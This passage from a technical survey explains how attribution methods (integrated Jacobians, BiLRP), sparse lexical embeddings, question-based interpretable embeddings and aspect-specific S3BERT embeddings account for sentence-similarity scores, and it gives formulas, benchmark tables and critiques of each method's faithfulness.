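In the coffee example, the shares of "hot" and "coffee" are $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$, and those of "cold" and "coffee" are $(0,-1)$ and $(2,0)$. The dot products are 4 for "coffee" with "coffee", −1 for "hot" with "cold", and 0 for the other two pairs. Dividing these by 5 gives the second column of the table. The methods differ in how they compute the shares when the layers aren't linear.

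*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) builds on integrated gradients, an established method for models with one input. "Siamese" means that the same network encodes both texts. Multiplying each input by the function's derivative with respect to it is an obvious way to divide the output between two inputs, but the shares can add up to the wrong total. For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ equals 6 at the point $(2,3)$, but the shares add up to $2 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 = 12$.

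Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a straight line that runs from a reference input to the actual one. With $(0,0)$ as the reference, the derivatives at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way are $3\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, and their averages are 1.5 and 1. The contributions are $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ and $3 \times 1 = 3$, which add up to 6. In general, for an input $a$ and a reference $r$,

$$f(a) - f(r) = \sum_i (a_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(a - r)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

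The two sides are always equal, a property called completeness.

An encoder has hundreds of outputs, so Möller and colleagues apply the formula to each number in the embedding. A table of all the derivatives of several outputs with respect to several inputs is called a Jacobian, and averaging it along the line gives the integrated Jacobian $J_a$. The formula then becomes

$$e(a) - e(r_a) = J_a\,(a - r_a).$$

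The same holds for the second text $b$ with its own reference $r_b$. If both references have an embedding of zero, the dot product is

$$e(a) \cdot e(b) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (a - r_a)_i\, \big(J_a^{\top} J_b\big)_{ij}\, (b - r_b)_j.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over every number in every token vector. For texts of 12 and 10 tokens with 768 numbers per token, the sum has about 71 million terms. Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a 12 by 10 table whose entries add up to the score.

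A computer can't average over infinitely many points, so it uses $N$ evenly spaced ones. The error is easy to measure because it is the difference between the table's total and the score. In one published example, a pair of sentences about coffee scores 0.82, and with 500 points the table's total is off by 0.001. The strongest links in the table connect "coffee" with "coffee", and "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

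### What the exact version requires

Ordinary encoders have no input with an embedding of zero. Möller and colleagues therefore used a string of padding tokens, which normally fill up short texts in a batch, as the reference. They subtracted its embedding from every embedding, which made the reference's own embedding zero. But cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, which has no direction, so they had to use the dot product as the similarity score.

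Both changes alter the scores, so the encoder needs further training. Möller and colleagues fine-tuned MPNet with and without the changes on the STS benchmark, a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Without the changes, the rank correlation between the model's cosines and the ratings was 87.6 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). With them, it was 85.9, which the researchers consider a small drop. However, the attributions explain the dot product, and the changed model's dot products reached only 82.6. Someone who wants exact explanations of the scores must therefore accept a correlation five points below that of the unchanged model's cosines.

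Möller and colleagues prove only that the attributions have the correct total, although they describe the attributions themselves as provably correct. In the coffee example, two very different tables had the same total. Completeness also holds for any reference with an embedding of zero, and another reference could divide the score differently. In addition, the points on the line between a sentence and a string of padding don't correspond to any text, so the averages depend partly on how the encoder processes inputs that never occurred in training.

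### The choice of layer

The calculation can start from the vectors in any layer, but later layers need far fewer points to reach a small error. For MPNet's ninth layer, 50 points reduced the average error to 0.005. The seventh layer needed 1,000 points to reach 0.002, and for the layers closest to the input, the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 points. The calculation was easier for a RoBERTa model of the same depth, with an error of about 0.01 when starting from the input itself.

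The choice of layer also changes the explanation. When Möller and colleagues used MPNet's final token vectors, 95% of the entries were positive, but when they used the eleventh layer, 38% were negative. In one sentence, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning, and it lowers the score in the tables for layers seven and eleven but not in the one for the output. In the coffee example, averaging the token vectors changed the contribution of "hot" and "cold" from −0.20 to 0.15, which shows how this can happen.

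The table that links "not … good" with "bad" comes from layer nine. By then, nine layers have mixed information between the words, so "bad" matches the vectors at the positions of "not" and "good", which may contain much of the rest of the sentence. Tables for late layers are quick to compute, but they only partly separate the words' contributions.

The few largest entries cannot replace the whole table either. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the largest 5% of entries added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so their sum can be several times the score or less than zero. Reducing the standard deviation to 5% requires at least 78% of all entries, or 78 of the 100 entries for two sentences of ten tokens each.

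### Passing relevance backwards

BiLRP computes the shares differently. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed it for images and scanned astronomical tables. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the output and passes its value back one layer at a time. Each unit $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the units $j$ that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $q_{jk}$:

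$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} q_{j'k}}\, R_k.$$

For example, a unit with the value 6 that received 4 from one input and 2 from another passes two thirds of its relevance to the first and one third to the second. BiLRP does this separately for every number $m$ in the embedding. Each token $i$ of the first text ends up with a list of relevances $R_{im}$, which is its share of the embedding, and the contribution of a pair of tokens is

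$$R_{ij} = \sum_m R_{im}\, R'_{jm},$$

where $R'_{jm}$ is the relevance of token $j$ in the second text.

Eberle and colleagues proved that, for networks that use ReLU units and add no constants, the contributions add up to the score. Transformers need extra rules. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by an attention weight, and both depend on the text. Crediting both at full strength would double count, as in the $x_1 x_2$ example. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, treat the attention weights as constants, so all the credit goes to the vectors. They do the same with the divisor in layer normalisation, a step that rescales the token vectors. The totals then come close to the score, and Vasileiou and Eberle attribute the remaining gap to the constants that transformers add in each layer.

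For $x_1 x_2$, a rule of this kind would assign the whole 6 to one input, while integrated gradients assigns 3 to each. Both divisions are complete because they add up to 6. BiLRP's rule could give too little credit to a word like "not", which might affect the score mainly by redirecting attention.

### Testing BiLRP on a task with a known answer

Vasileiou and Eberle tested whether BiLRP finds the right pairs. They fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences share, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentence pairs. For this task, a correct table should link only identical nouns. They compared the correct tables with those from three methods, using a cosine that is 1 for a perfect match:

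| Method | Agreement with the correct table |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Matching of final token vectors | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

Hessian × Product uses derivatives only at the actual inputs, much like the calculation that gave 12 instead of 6. Matching the token vectors linked identical words of every kind, even those the model had learned to ignore. This is the most direct evidence that such matches can look right and still be unfaithful. The test assumes that the model counts shared nouns, but the model could also have learned to use other clues. BiLRP's own agreement is also far from perfect.

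In a second test, they added each sentence's tokens one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the embedding approached that of the whole sentence. BiLRP's order worked best for all the models and datasets they tried. But this test uses only each token's total relevance, so a method could do well on it while matching tokens to the wrong ones in the other sentence.

### How much the calculations cost

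BiLRP needs one backward pass through the network for each number in each embedding. For two sentences with 768 numbers in each embedding, that is 1,536 passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Embeddings from the largest Harrier model have seven times as many numbers, and each pass would go through a much larger network. A text's shares don't depend on the other text, so explaining one query's scores against 100 documents takes 101 sets of shares, not 200.

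Integrated Jacobians take more computation because they need the derivatives of every number in the embedding at each point on the line. With 768 numbers and 500 points, that is 384,000 sets of derivatives per text. Computers can process many of them at once, but memory then becomes a problem. For a text of 100 tokens, a single Jacobian has about 59 million entries, which take up 236 megabytes at standard precision. Starting from a later layer makes each pass shorter and usually reduces the number of points needed.

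For images, Eberle and colleagues saved time by projecting the network's output onto 100 random directions, and found the explanations detailed enough. Such a projection would be riskier for comparing close scores. For two embeddings of length 1, a standard random projection to 100 dimensions typically changes the dot product by 0.10 to 0.14, which is more than the difference in score between many neighbouring search results.

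### Explaining unmodified encoders

Most people want to explain an encoder they already use rather than a specially trained variant. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó published an approximate version of their method for this purpose in 2024. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) describes XPLAINSIM, a Python package that includes this version and can produce a table of token pairs for most current embedding models. The package also contains two methods that compare texts by named aspects of meaning.

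The approximation is easiest to see from what the table adds up to. If the padding references $r_a$ and $r_b$ don't have embeddings of zero, the formula for integrated Jacobians gives

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} = \text{sim}(a,b) - \text{sim}(a,r_b) - \text{sim}(r_a,b) + \text{sim}(r_a,r_b),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the entry for tokens $i$ and $j$. The last three terms can't all be close to zero if the two texts have the same length, because the references are then identical and have a cosine of 1. Suppose the texts score 0.82 with each other and 0.3 and 0.4 with the padding. The table then adds up to 1.12. The extra terms also vary between documents, so the difference between two documents' tables need not match the difference between their scores. Users can check the size of the problem for any pair of texts by embedding the references.

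The raw tables also tend to be rather flat, with no clear pattern, so XPLAINSIM offers two ways to reduce them to a few links. MaxAlign keeps a pair of tokens only if each is the other's strongest match. FlowAlign uses optimal transport to distribute one unit of weight from each token across the other text, favoring pairs with high attribution. In one example comparing "The dog runs after the kitten in the yard" with a German counterpart, FlowAlign links "dog" with "Hund" and "kitten" with "Katze".

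Opitz and colleagues compared such links with human word alignments for English and ten other European languages. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of links that are correct with the share of correct links found. Linking words by position alone scores 0.253.

| Encoder | MaxAlign | FlowAlign |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (no training on sentence similarity) | 0.114 | 0.494 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 0.507 | 0.632 |
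| Multilingual GTE | 0.566 | 0.637 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.591 | 0.638 |

The trained encoders' attributions contain information about which words translate each other, although contrastive training never labels individual words. But much of the clean word alignment comes from FlowAlign, which more than quadruples XLM-R's alignment score using the same raw attributions, probably because it forces every token to be matched. After this step, the links no longer add up to the similarity score. Their agreement with human alignments shows that they are plausible, but an encoder could still compute its similarity score in a way that doesn't follow the word-by-word translation.

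The calculations remain too expensive for long documents without further changes, as Opitz and colleagues acknowledge.

### Nouns, verbs and function words

Researchers can use tables for many sentence pairs to study which kinds of words matter most. Möller and colleagues found that the largest contributions mostly involve nouns and verbs. Vasileiou and Eberle computed BiLRP tables for all 1,379 pairs in the STS test set and added up the relevance for each combination of word types. For Sentence-BERT, the totals were highest for nouns paired with nouns, with the marker that ends each text, and with verbs.

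These totals depend on how common each type is. Two sentences with four nouns, one verb and one end marker each form 16 noun–noun pairs, eight noun–marker pairs, eight noun–verb pairs and one verb–verb pair. If every pair contributed equally, the totals would rank in much the same order as those Vasileiou and Eberle found. Nikolaev and Padó changed one part of a sentence at a time, so their experiments are better evidence that an individual noun counts for more than an individual verb.

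Comparisons between models avoid this problem because the sentences stay the same. In plain BERT with mean pooling, the largest total contribution came from matching one text's end marker with the other's. Every text has this marker, so the match probably does little to distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones. This contribution was far smaller in Sentence-BERT, whose scores agree much better with human ratings (a correlation of 84.7, against 47.3 for plain BERT).

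A similar comparison suggests that multilingual BERT without similarity training often fails to match a word with its translation. Its correlation with human ratings was between 47.3 and 58.5 when both sentences were in the same language, but between 24.8 and 35.5 when one was in English and the other in German, Russian or Chinese. Noun–noun and verb–verb pairs also contributed less to the similarity score when one sentence was in English and the other in German than when both were in English.

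In biomedical sentences, the word pairs that contributed most to Sentence-BERT's similarity scores included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer". For SGPT, an encoder built on a text-generating model, the top pairs included the name of a gene-regulating molecule with "regulates". Vasileiou and Eberle conclude that SGPT is better at matching specialist terms. The evidence is thin, because the lists come from about 25 sentence pairs and two of SGPT's top five matches involve the word "of".

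Retrievers seem to learn to give most stop words, such as "the" and "of", little weight. Opitz and colleagues studied a MiniLM encoder trained on MS MARCO and added up the contributions of each word in the relevant passages. For stop words, 97.6% of the totals were within 0.05 of zero. Totals for other words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70, though many of these were also near zero. Since no cosine exceeds 1, negative contributions from other words, or the extra terms from the references, must cancel part of the 1.70.

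### Negation in the tables

The stop-word result may also be relevant to negation. Opitz and colleagues used the stop-word list from NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, and that list includes "no" and "not". An encoder that disregards nearly every word on the list may well disregard negation too, which would fit the poor results of single-vector retrievers on NevIR. But the published figures don't list "not" separately from words like "the", and the rare stop words with larger contributions could be the negations.

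The tables by Möller and colleagues give a more favourable impression, with "poorly" lowering a score and "not … good" matching "bad". These are single examples from encoders that the researchers had fine-tuned on human similarity ratings. A negative entry also doesn't mean that the word lowers the score enough. If "poorly" subtracts 0.05 when people would consider the sentences opposites, the encoder still gets the pair wrong, even though the table correctly shows a negative contribution.

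Vasileiou and Eberle suggest why this might happen. On the biomedical sentences, all the encoders were more accurate for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones. For dissimilar pairs, Sentence-BERT still matched related words, such as "tumor" with "cancer". Matching related words works well when two texts agree, but poorly for detecting that two texts about the same tumor reach opposite conclusions.

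## Can every dimension be given a meaning in advance?

Attribution methods and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to explain an encoder that has already been trained. Some researchers instead decide what each dimension will mean before they embed any text. Readers can then look up what a dimension means, whereas they have to infer the meaning of an SAE feature from the texts that activate it.

### One coordinate for each word

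The oldest embeddings of this kind are word counts. Each coordinate belongs to one word in a fixed vocabulary, and its value is the number of times the word occurs in the text. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum over the words the texts share, so anyone can check it by hand. But Opitz and colleagues point out that word counts can't match paraphrases. For example, "The physician fell ill" and "a doctor got sick" share no words, so their dot product is zero.

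SPLADE, which Thibault Formal, Benjamin Piwowarski and Stéphane Clinchant introduced in 2021, also has one coordinate per word piece, but a neural network sets the values. It uses BERT's word-prediction component, which gives every word piece $j$ in the vocabulary a score $u_{t,j}$ for each token $t$ of the text. In SPLADE's second version, the weight of word piece $j$ is

$$w_j = \max_t \, \log\big(1 + \text{ReLU}(u_{t,j})\big).$$

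A word piece whose scores are all negative gets no weight at all. The logarithm stops a single word from dominating, since raising a score from 4 to 40 raises the weight only from 1.6 to 3.7. Training combines a contrastive loss with a penalty on word pieces that are active in many texts, which keeps most weights at zero. The similarity score is

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_j w_j(q)\, w_j(d),$$

so the contributions of the shared word pieces add up to it exactly. There are no terms for pairs of different features, which complicated the explanations based on SAEs.

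SPLADE can give weight to words that the text doesn't contain. For example, a passage about a doctor can have a weight for "physician". These expansion words let SPLADE match paraphrases. On MS MARCO, the first version reached an MRR@10 of 0.322, compared with 0.184 for BM25.

Expansion words can also puzzle a reader. Suppose a passage about jaguars in the rainforest has a weight for "car". The list of contributions shows how much "car" added to the score, but not which words in the passage produced that weight. The weight may come from the other meaning of "jaguar", the car maker, or the network may use the "car" coordinate for something else that helps with ranking.

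The training objective doesn't prevent this second possibility. If the coordinates for "car" and "river" traded places in every text, all the scores and the penalty would stay the same. The coordinates match their names mainly because training starts from BERT's word-prediction component, where they already match.

### Asking a language model questions

Words are a limited set of labels. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses yes/no questions instead. Its method, QA-Emb, gives a language model a text and a question such as "Does the input mention time?" and records 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Building the embedding requires choosing the questions but not training a network.

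Researchers designed QA-Emb to study how the brain responds to language. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories while a scanner recorded activity at about 100,000 places in the brain. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and smaller language models answered them for each run of ten words in the stories. A linear regression then predicted brain activity from the answers.

On new stories, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the recordings. That is low, but plain BERT embeddings did slightly worse, and the best Llama embeddings did only slightly better. QA-Emb also beat Eng1000, an established readable method with 985 word-based features, by 26%.

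For one participant, a model with only 29 questions beat Eng1000, with a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118. A model this small fits on a page. Its question about physical settings had high weights in brain areas that earlier research had linked to places. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* similarly reports that 35 questions chosen from 606 beat Eng1000 by 13.9%.

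Even in a list of only 29 clear questions, the weight on a single question can mean little. Two of the questions ask whether the sentence "mentions" a specific location and whether it "references" one. Their answers should nearly always agree, so the regression could divide the weight between them in many ways without changing its predictions much.

QA-Emb is also slow, because the language model answers every question separately. Benara and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict all 674 answers at once. It gave the same answer as the language model only 88.5% of the time, yet the correlation with brain activity barely fell, from 0.114 to 0.111. They explain that each prediction combines many answers, so individual errors matter little. By the same reasoning, good predictions are weak evidence that the individual answers are right.

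QA-Emb did poorly as a search method on its own. With 2,000 questions, its mean reciprocal rank on a small MS MARCO test was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25. Combining the two raised the score to 0.80, so the answers contain some information that word matching misses.

### Questions that separate similar texts

A language model that writes questions from a few examples tends to produce very general ones, and the answer is "yes" for a large share of texts. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CQG-MBQA, which avoids this by writing questions that distinguish a group of texts from similar groups.

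Sun and colleagues embedded 6.8 million texts with an ordinary encoder, AnglE, and sorted them into 5,000 clusters. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini six of the cluster's texts, 18 from neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and had it generate ten questions whose answer should be "yes" only for the first six. In their example, asking whether an animal uses echolocation separates whales and dolphins from sharks, but asking whether it lives in water does not.

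To filter the questions, GPT-4o-mini answered each one for five more texts from the cluster and five from outside it. The quality of a question is

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{"yes" answers inside}}{5} - \frac{\text{"yes" answers outside}}{5},$$

so a question with four "yes" answers inside and one outside scores 0.6. Sun and colleagues kept at most four questions per cluster and removed near-duplicates, which left 9,614.

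Having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages would cost about $245,000. Sun and colleagues instead trained a small classifier for each question on GPT-4o-mini's answers for about 1,000 texts. The classifier takes only the AnglE embedding as input and outputs the probability of a "yes", and any probability above 0.5 becomes a 1. This reduces the cost to about $41.

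### A score made of answers

A version with three questions shows how such an embedding produces a score. The texts and questions are invented.

| Text | About medicine? | Reports a study? | Mentions children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A trial found that the vaccine protects infants." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: "A trial found that the drug relieves back pain." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: "Children planted trees in the park." | 0 | 0 | 1 |

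If $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of "yes" answers for two texts and $n_{xy}$ is the number they share, the cosine is

$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{n_{xy}}{\sqrt{n_x\, n_y}}.$$

A and B share two answers and score $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} \approx 0.82$. A and C score 0.58, and B and C score zero. A reader can see that A and B match because both report medical studies.

The same embedding would give "A trial found that the vaccine does not protect infants" a perfect score of 1 with A, because none of its questions is about the result. Adding the question "Did the treatment work?" lowers the score to 0.87. This kind of embedding can represent only the differences its questions cover, but a developer can read the list of questions and notice what is missing.

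With thousands of questions, the explanation gets much longer. Sun and colleagues define cognitive load as the number of shared "yes" answers, $n_{xy}$, because a person would have to read that many questions to understand the score. On sentence-similarity tests, the average was 449 for CQG-MBQA, 1,467 for questions written in the style of QA-Emb, and 6 for word counts.

A short list can't replace the 449 questions, because every shared "yes" adds the same amount to the score, $1/\sqrt{n_x n_y}$. Ten of them explain about 2% of it. The classifiers' probabilities could rank the questions, but the score uses only the ones and zeros they are converted to.

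Cognitive load also doesn't test people's understanding. It counts a vague question and a precise one equally, and an embedding in which every answer was "no" would have a perfect cognitive load of zero. Testing understanding would require asking people to use the questions, for example to predict which of two texts the model ranks higher, as Park and colleagues did with SAE features.

### From specific questions to general ones

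Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, tried to shorten explanations by arranging the questions in four levels. They divided the same collection of texts into 40 clusters, split each into five, and repeated the split twice more. They wrote and filtered questions at every level much as Sun and colleagues did, but without the limit of four per cluster. They also rebuilt CQG-MBQA without this limit as a baseline.

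The table shows results with a threshold of 0.5. Similarity is the rank correlation with human ratings, clustering measures how well groups of embeddings match known categories, and retrieval is nDCG@10. A perfect score on each is 100.

| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most general) | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
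| 4 (most specific) | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |

Better scores come with a higher cognitive load. Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise, because the fourth has a much higher load and performs only slightly better. That is fair for the similarity results, but in retrieval the third level loses more than four points.

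When there are few questions and the threshold is high, general questions work better than the same number of randomly chosen specific ones. This makes sense because most specific questions then get a "no" for nearly every text.

The hierarchy can also shorten an explanation without changing the score. Each question has a "parent" one level up, chosen using a model that predicts whether one statement follows from another. The embedding still uses the specific questions, but the reader sees only their parents, which are often fewer because several questions can share one. In one example, a question about explaining a concept and another about use in coursework are both replaced by "Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills?"

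The shorter explanation is faithful only if the parent follows from the specific question. Oda and colleagues report that, for many pairs of levels, this holds for more than 67% of the questions. The same model chose the parents and made this judgement, so the true share could be lower. In the same example, a question about health or medical conditions is replaced by one about "physical or anatomical concepts", which would be wrong for a text about depression.

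The choice of threshold creates another conflict, because performance was best at about 0.3, where the embedding can record a "yes" even when the classifier considers a "no" more likely. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold may produce answers that people would disagree with, and call for a fuller evaluation with human readers.

### Comparing a text with 500 others

LDIR, by Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, needs far fewer coordinates because their values aren't limited to 0 and 1. Each coordinate is the cosine similarity between the text $x$ and a fixed "anchor text" $a_j$:

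$$s_j = \text{sim}(a_j, x).$$

Wang and colleagues got varied anchors by repeatedly picking the text in a large collection that was farthest from the anchors they already had. In one of their examples, a paper title about recognising names in text scores 0.76 with an anchor about the same task and 0.38 with one about antennas.

They tested 200 and 500 anchors with several encoders. The next table compares the version that uses AnglE and 500 anchors to AnglE itself, CQG-MBQA and word-based methods, on the same measures as before.

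| Embedding | Coordinates | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 1,024 | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 38.7 | 46.7 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 10.6 | 24.0 |
| BM25 | – | – | – | 43.2 |

LDIR performs much better than CQG-MBQA, especially in retrieval, but its coordinates are harder to read. *QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note about a lung cancer patient with chest pain. One of the three anchors with the highest values was a horoscope for people born under the sign of Cancer, at 0.497. The encoder may have responded to the word "cancer", but the value doesn't show whether it did. LDIR explains the similarity between two texts using 500 other similarity scores, each computed by an ordinary encoder.

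Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and rate LDIR's interpretability as "medium", below that of question-based embeddings. LDIR can have a lower cognitive load, but that may not make it easier to interpret. When they set each text's 25 highest values to 1 and the rest to 0, the load was 14, compared with an estimated 43 for CQG-MBQA with 1,000 questions and about the same similarity score. Reading 14 unrelated passages and guessing what they have in common with a text could easily take more effort than reading 43 questions.

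### Questions from a medical ontology

General questions can be too vague for specialists. For the same lung cancer patient, one of CQG-MBQA's top questions was whether the article avoids promoting extreme diets or quick fixes. Tang and colleagues therefore used UMLS, a large medical reference system that gives each concept one identifier, whatever term a text uses for it. *Biomedical Interpretable Entity Representations* (2021) had already used an ontology such as UMLS to define readable vectors for single medical entities.

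Tang and colleagues sorted five million paragraphs of medical literature into 2,500 clusters and identified the UMLS concepts in each cluster. A language model was given these concepts and sample texts, and wrote questions to distinguish the texts inside the cluster from those outside. After filtering, 8,855 questions remained.

They built embeddings from these questions in two ways. One version predicts the answers with trained classifiers, as CQG-MBQA does. The other embeds the text and all the questions with MedEmbed, an ordinary medical encoder. It then gives a 1 to the 256 questions most relevant to the text, while avoiding questions that are too similar to each other.

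| Embedding | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed | 87.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 |
| QIME, predicted answers | 61.9 | 43.6 | 32.2 |
| QIME, relevant questions | 79.7 | 44.9 | 41.1 |
| The same, without the ontology | 74.3 | 44.0 | 37.7 |
| LDIR with 500 anchors | 79.3 | 40.1 | 39.1 |

The ontology helps, though not by much in clustering. The similarity results come from only 100 sentence pairs, so small differences there mean little. The version based on relevance does better on all three tasks, but a 1 in that version means only that the encoder places the question close to the text, not that the answer is "yes". For the lung cancer patient, one of the top three questions is about a bacterial infection of the heart, which does not appear in the note. A doctor who read the 1 as a "yes" would conclude that the patient might have such an infection.

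In effect, the questions have become anchor texts, which may be why the results resemble LDIR's. Every text gets exactly 256 ones, even a two-word search query. Two texts with a cosine of 0.5 therefore have ones for 128 of the same questions, so the explanations are still long.

### Is built-in interpretability better than later explanation?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least for data whose variables already have clear meanings.

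Word counts meet her standard because a person can follow every step from the text to the score. CQG-MBQA and the versions of it by Oda and Tang meet it only in part. The step from the answers to the score is completely transparent, but the answers come from classifiers that take an ordinary opaque embedding as input, so how each named coordinate gets its value remains unexplained.

These classifiers are probes and share the weaknesses of other probes. A classifier for "Does the text report a study?" may respond to formal vocabulary instead and still be right most of the time. The classifiers also depend on what the encoder preserves. NevIR showed that many retrievers give nearly identical vectors to two paragraphs that differ in a negation. If AnglE does the same, most of its classifiers will give both paragraphs the same answers, including to questions about the negated fact.

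The classifiers' "yes" answers are also less reliable than their overall accuracy suggests. Sun and colleagues report that their classifiers agree with GPT-4o-mini in 96% of cases, but GPT-4o-mini answered "no" in 88% of the test cases, so a classifier that always answered "no" would agree 88% of the time. When the classifiers answered "yes", GPT-4o-mini agreed only 74% of the time. An explanation is made up of "yes" answers that two texts share. If errors on the two texts were independent, both answers would be right for only about 55% of these shared answers.

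GPT-4o-mini's answers can be wrong too. Benara and colleagues found that language models did little better than guessing when asked whether a text was about mathematics research, because they also answered "yes" for texts from other quantitative fields. Some questions have no sensible answer for certain texts. In an example from Oda and colleagues, the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" gets a "yes" to whether the article is likely to be used in coursework.

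Readers can at least notice such errors, because they can check an answer against the text, which they can't do with the entries in a table of token pairs. This advantage over later explanations is useful only when the list of answers is short enough to check.

Rudin's claim about accuracy has not held for sentence embeddings so far. CQG-MBQA scores 8 points below AnglE, the encoder it is built on, on similarity and 26 points below in retrieval. In retrieval it also scores below BM25, which is far easier to understand. The gap to today's best encoders is probably larger, but none of these studies measured it. Oda and colleagues still built on AnglE in 2026 and took their scores for ordinary encoders from Sun and colleagues' 2024 comparison.

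## Can similarity be divided into named aspects of meaning?

A group of coordinates can correspond to a named aspect of meaning even if single coordinates don't. The survey by Opitz and colleagues gives the example of "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", which have a similarity score of 0.76. Dividing the score into aspects could show that the sentences agree on the action and differ in the number of men.

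### Comparing sentences as graphs

Abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation from linguistics, already separates aspects of meaning. It represents a sentence's meaning as a graph, with nodes for events and things and labelled links for the relations between them. In the graph for "The dog bites the man", one link from "bite" marks the dog as the biter and another marks the man as the one bitten. Negation and quantities also have their own links.

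A program compares two graphs by matching their nodes so that as many concepts and links as possible agree. The graphs for "The dog bites the man" and "The man bites the dog" each have three concepts and two role links. If dog is matched with dog and man with man, all three concepts agree but neither link does, so the score is 3/5. No other matching scores higher. Comparing only the parts of the graphs that involve negation, or only those that involve quantities, gives a score for that aspect alone.

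XPLAINSIM, the toolkit by Opitz and colleagues, can explain similarity in terms of named aspects of meaning. For example, "Barack Obama holds a talk" and "Hillary Clinton holds a talk" get 80% overall, 100% for negation because neither sentence contains a negation, and 60% for named entities because both sentences name a person, but not the same one.

Graph comparison is slow because a parser first has to produce the graphs. In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) took 31 minutes to parse 1,000 sentence pairs, while an ordinary encoder compares the same pairs in about a second. A standard graph score also matched human ratings less closely on the STS benchmark, with a correlation of 57.2, compared with 83.1 for the encoder.

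### Training parts of an embedding to match the graphs

Opitz and Frank therefore trained an encoder, S3BERT, to predict the graph scores from the sentences alone. They started with a MiniLM encoder whose embeddings have 384 numbers, and assigned 16 numbers to each of 15 graph measures. The remaining 144 form a residual for everything the graphs don't cover. If $F_k$ and $F'_k$ are the parts of two embeddings assigned to measure $k$, and $M_k$ is the graph score, training minimises

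$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aspects}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\big(M_k - \beta_k\,\text{sim}(F_k, F'_k)\big)^2,$$

where $\beta_k$ is a learned scaling factor. A second loss keeps the overall similarity close to that of the original encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overall}} = \big(\text{sim}_{\text{original}}(x,y) - \text{sim}(x,y)\big)^2.$$

S3BERT's correlation with human ratings on the STS benchmark was 83.7, slightly better than the original encoder's, but it fell to 51.7 without the second loss.

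The next table shows rank correlations (multiplied by 100) with the graph scores on 2,500 new sentence pairs. For the middle column, an optimisation program picked the most suitable coordinates of the original embedding for each aspect.

| Aspect | Whole original embedding | Selected original coordinates | S3BERT part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 11.5 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Semantic roles | 48.3 | 44.9 | 60.8 |
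| Named entities | −14.4 | −0.3 | 51.1 |
| Coreference | 23.2 | 13.6 | 43.3 |
| Negation | −2.0 | 3.4 | 33.0 |

Training the parts helps a great deal, while selecting coordinates hardly helps. Many of the individual similarity scores make sense. A sentence about two cats looking at a window and one about a white cat looking out of a window have a similarity of 0.87 for concepts but −0.15 for quantities. "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese" have a similarity of 0.90 for concepts and −0.30 for negation.

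The low correlation for negation may be misleading. Opitz and Frank gave a pair the full graph score of 1 if neither sentence contained a negation, so a large share of the pairs probably tie. If one pair in twenty differed in negation and the rest tied, even a perfect detector would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.38 unless its scores also tied. A version that received the graphs, which label negation explicitly, still got only 35.5.

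### Do the named parts explain the score?

The overall cosine is a weighted sum of the similarities of the parts, with the residual counted as one of them:

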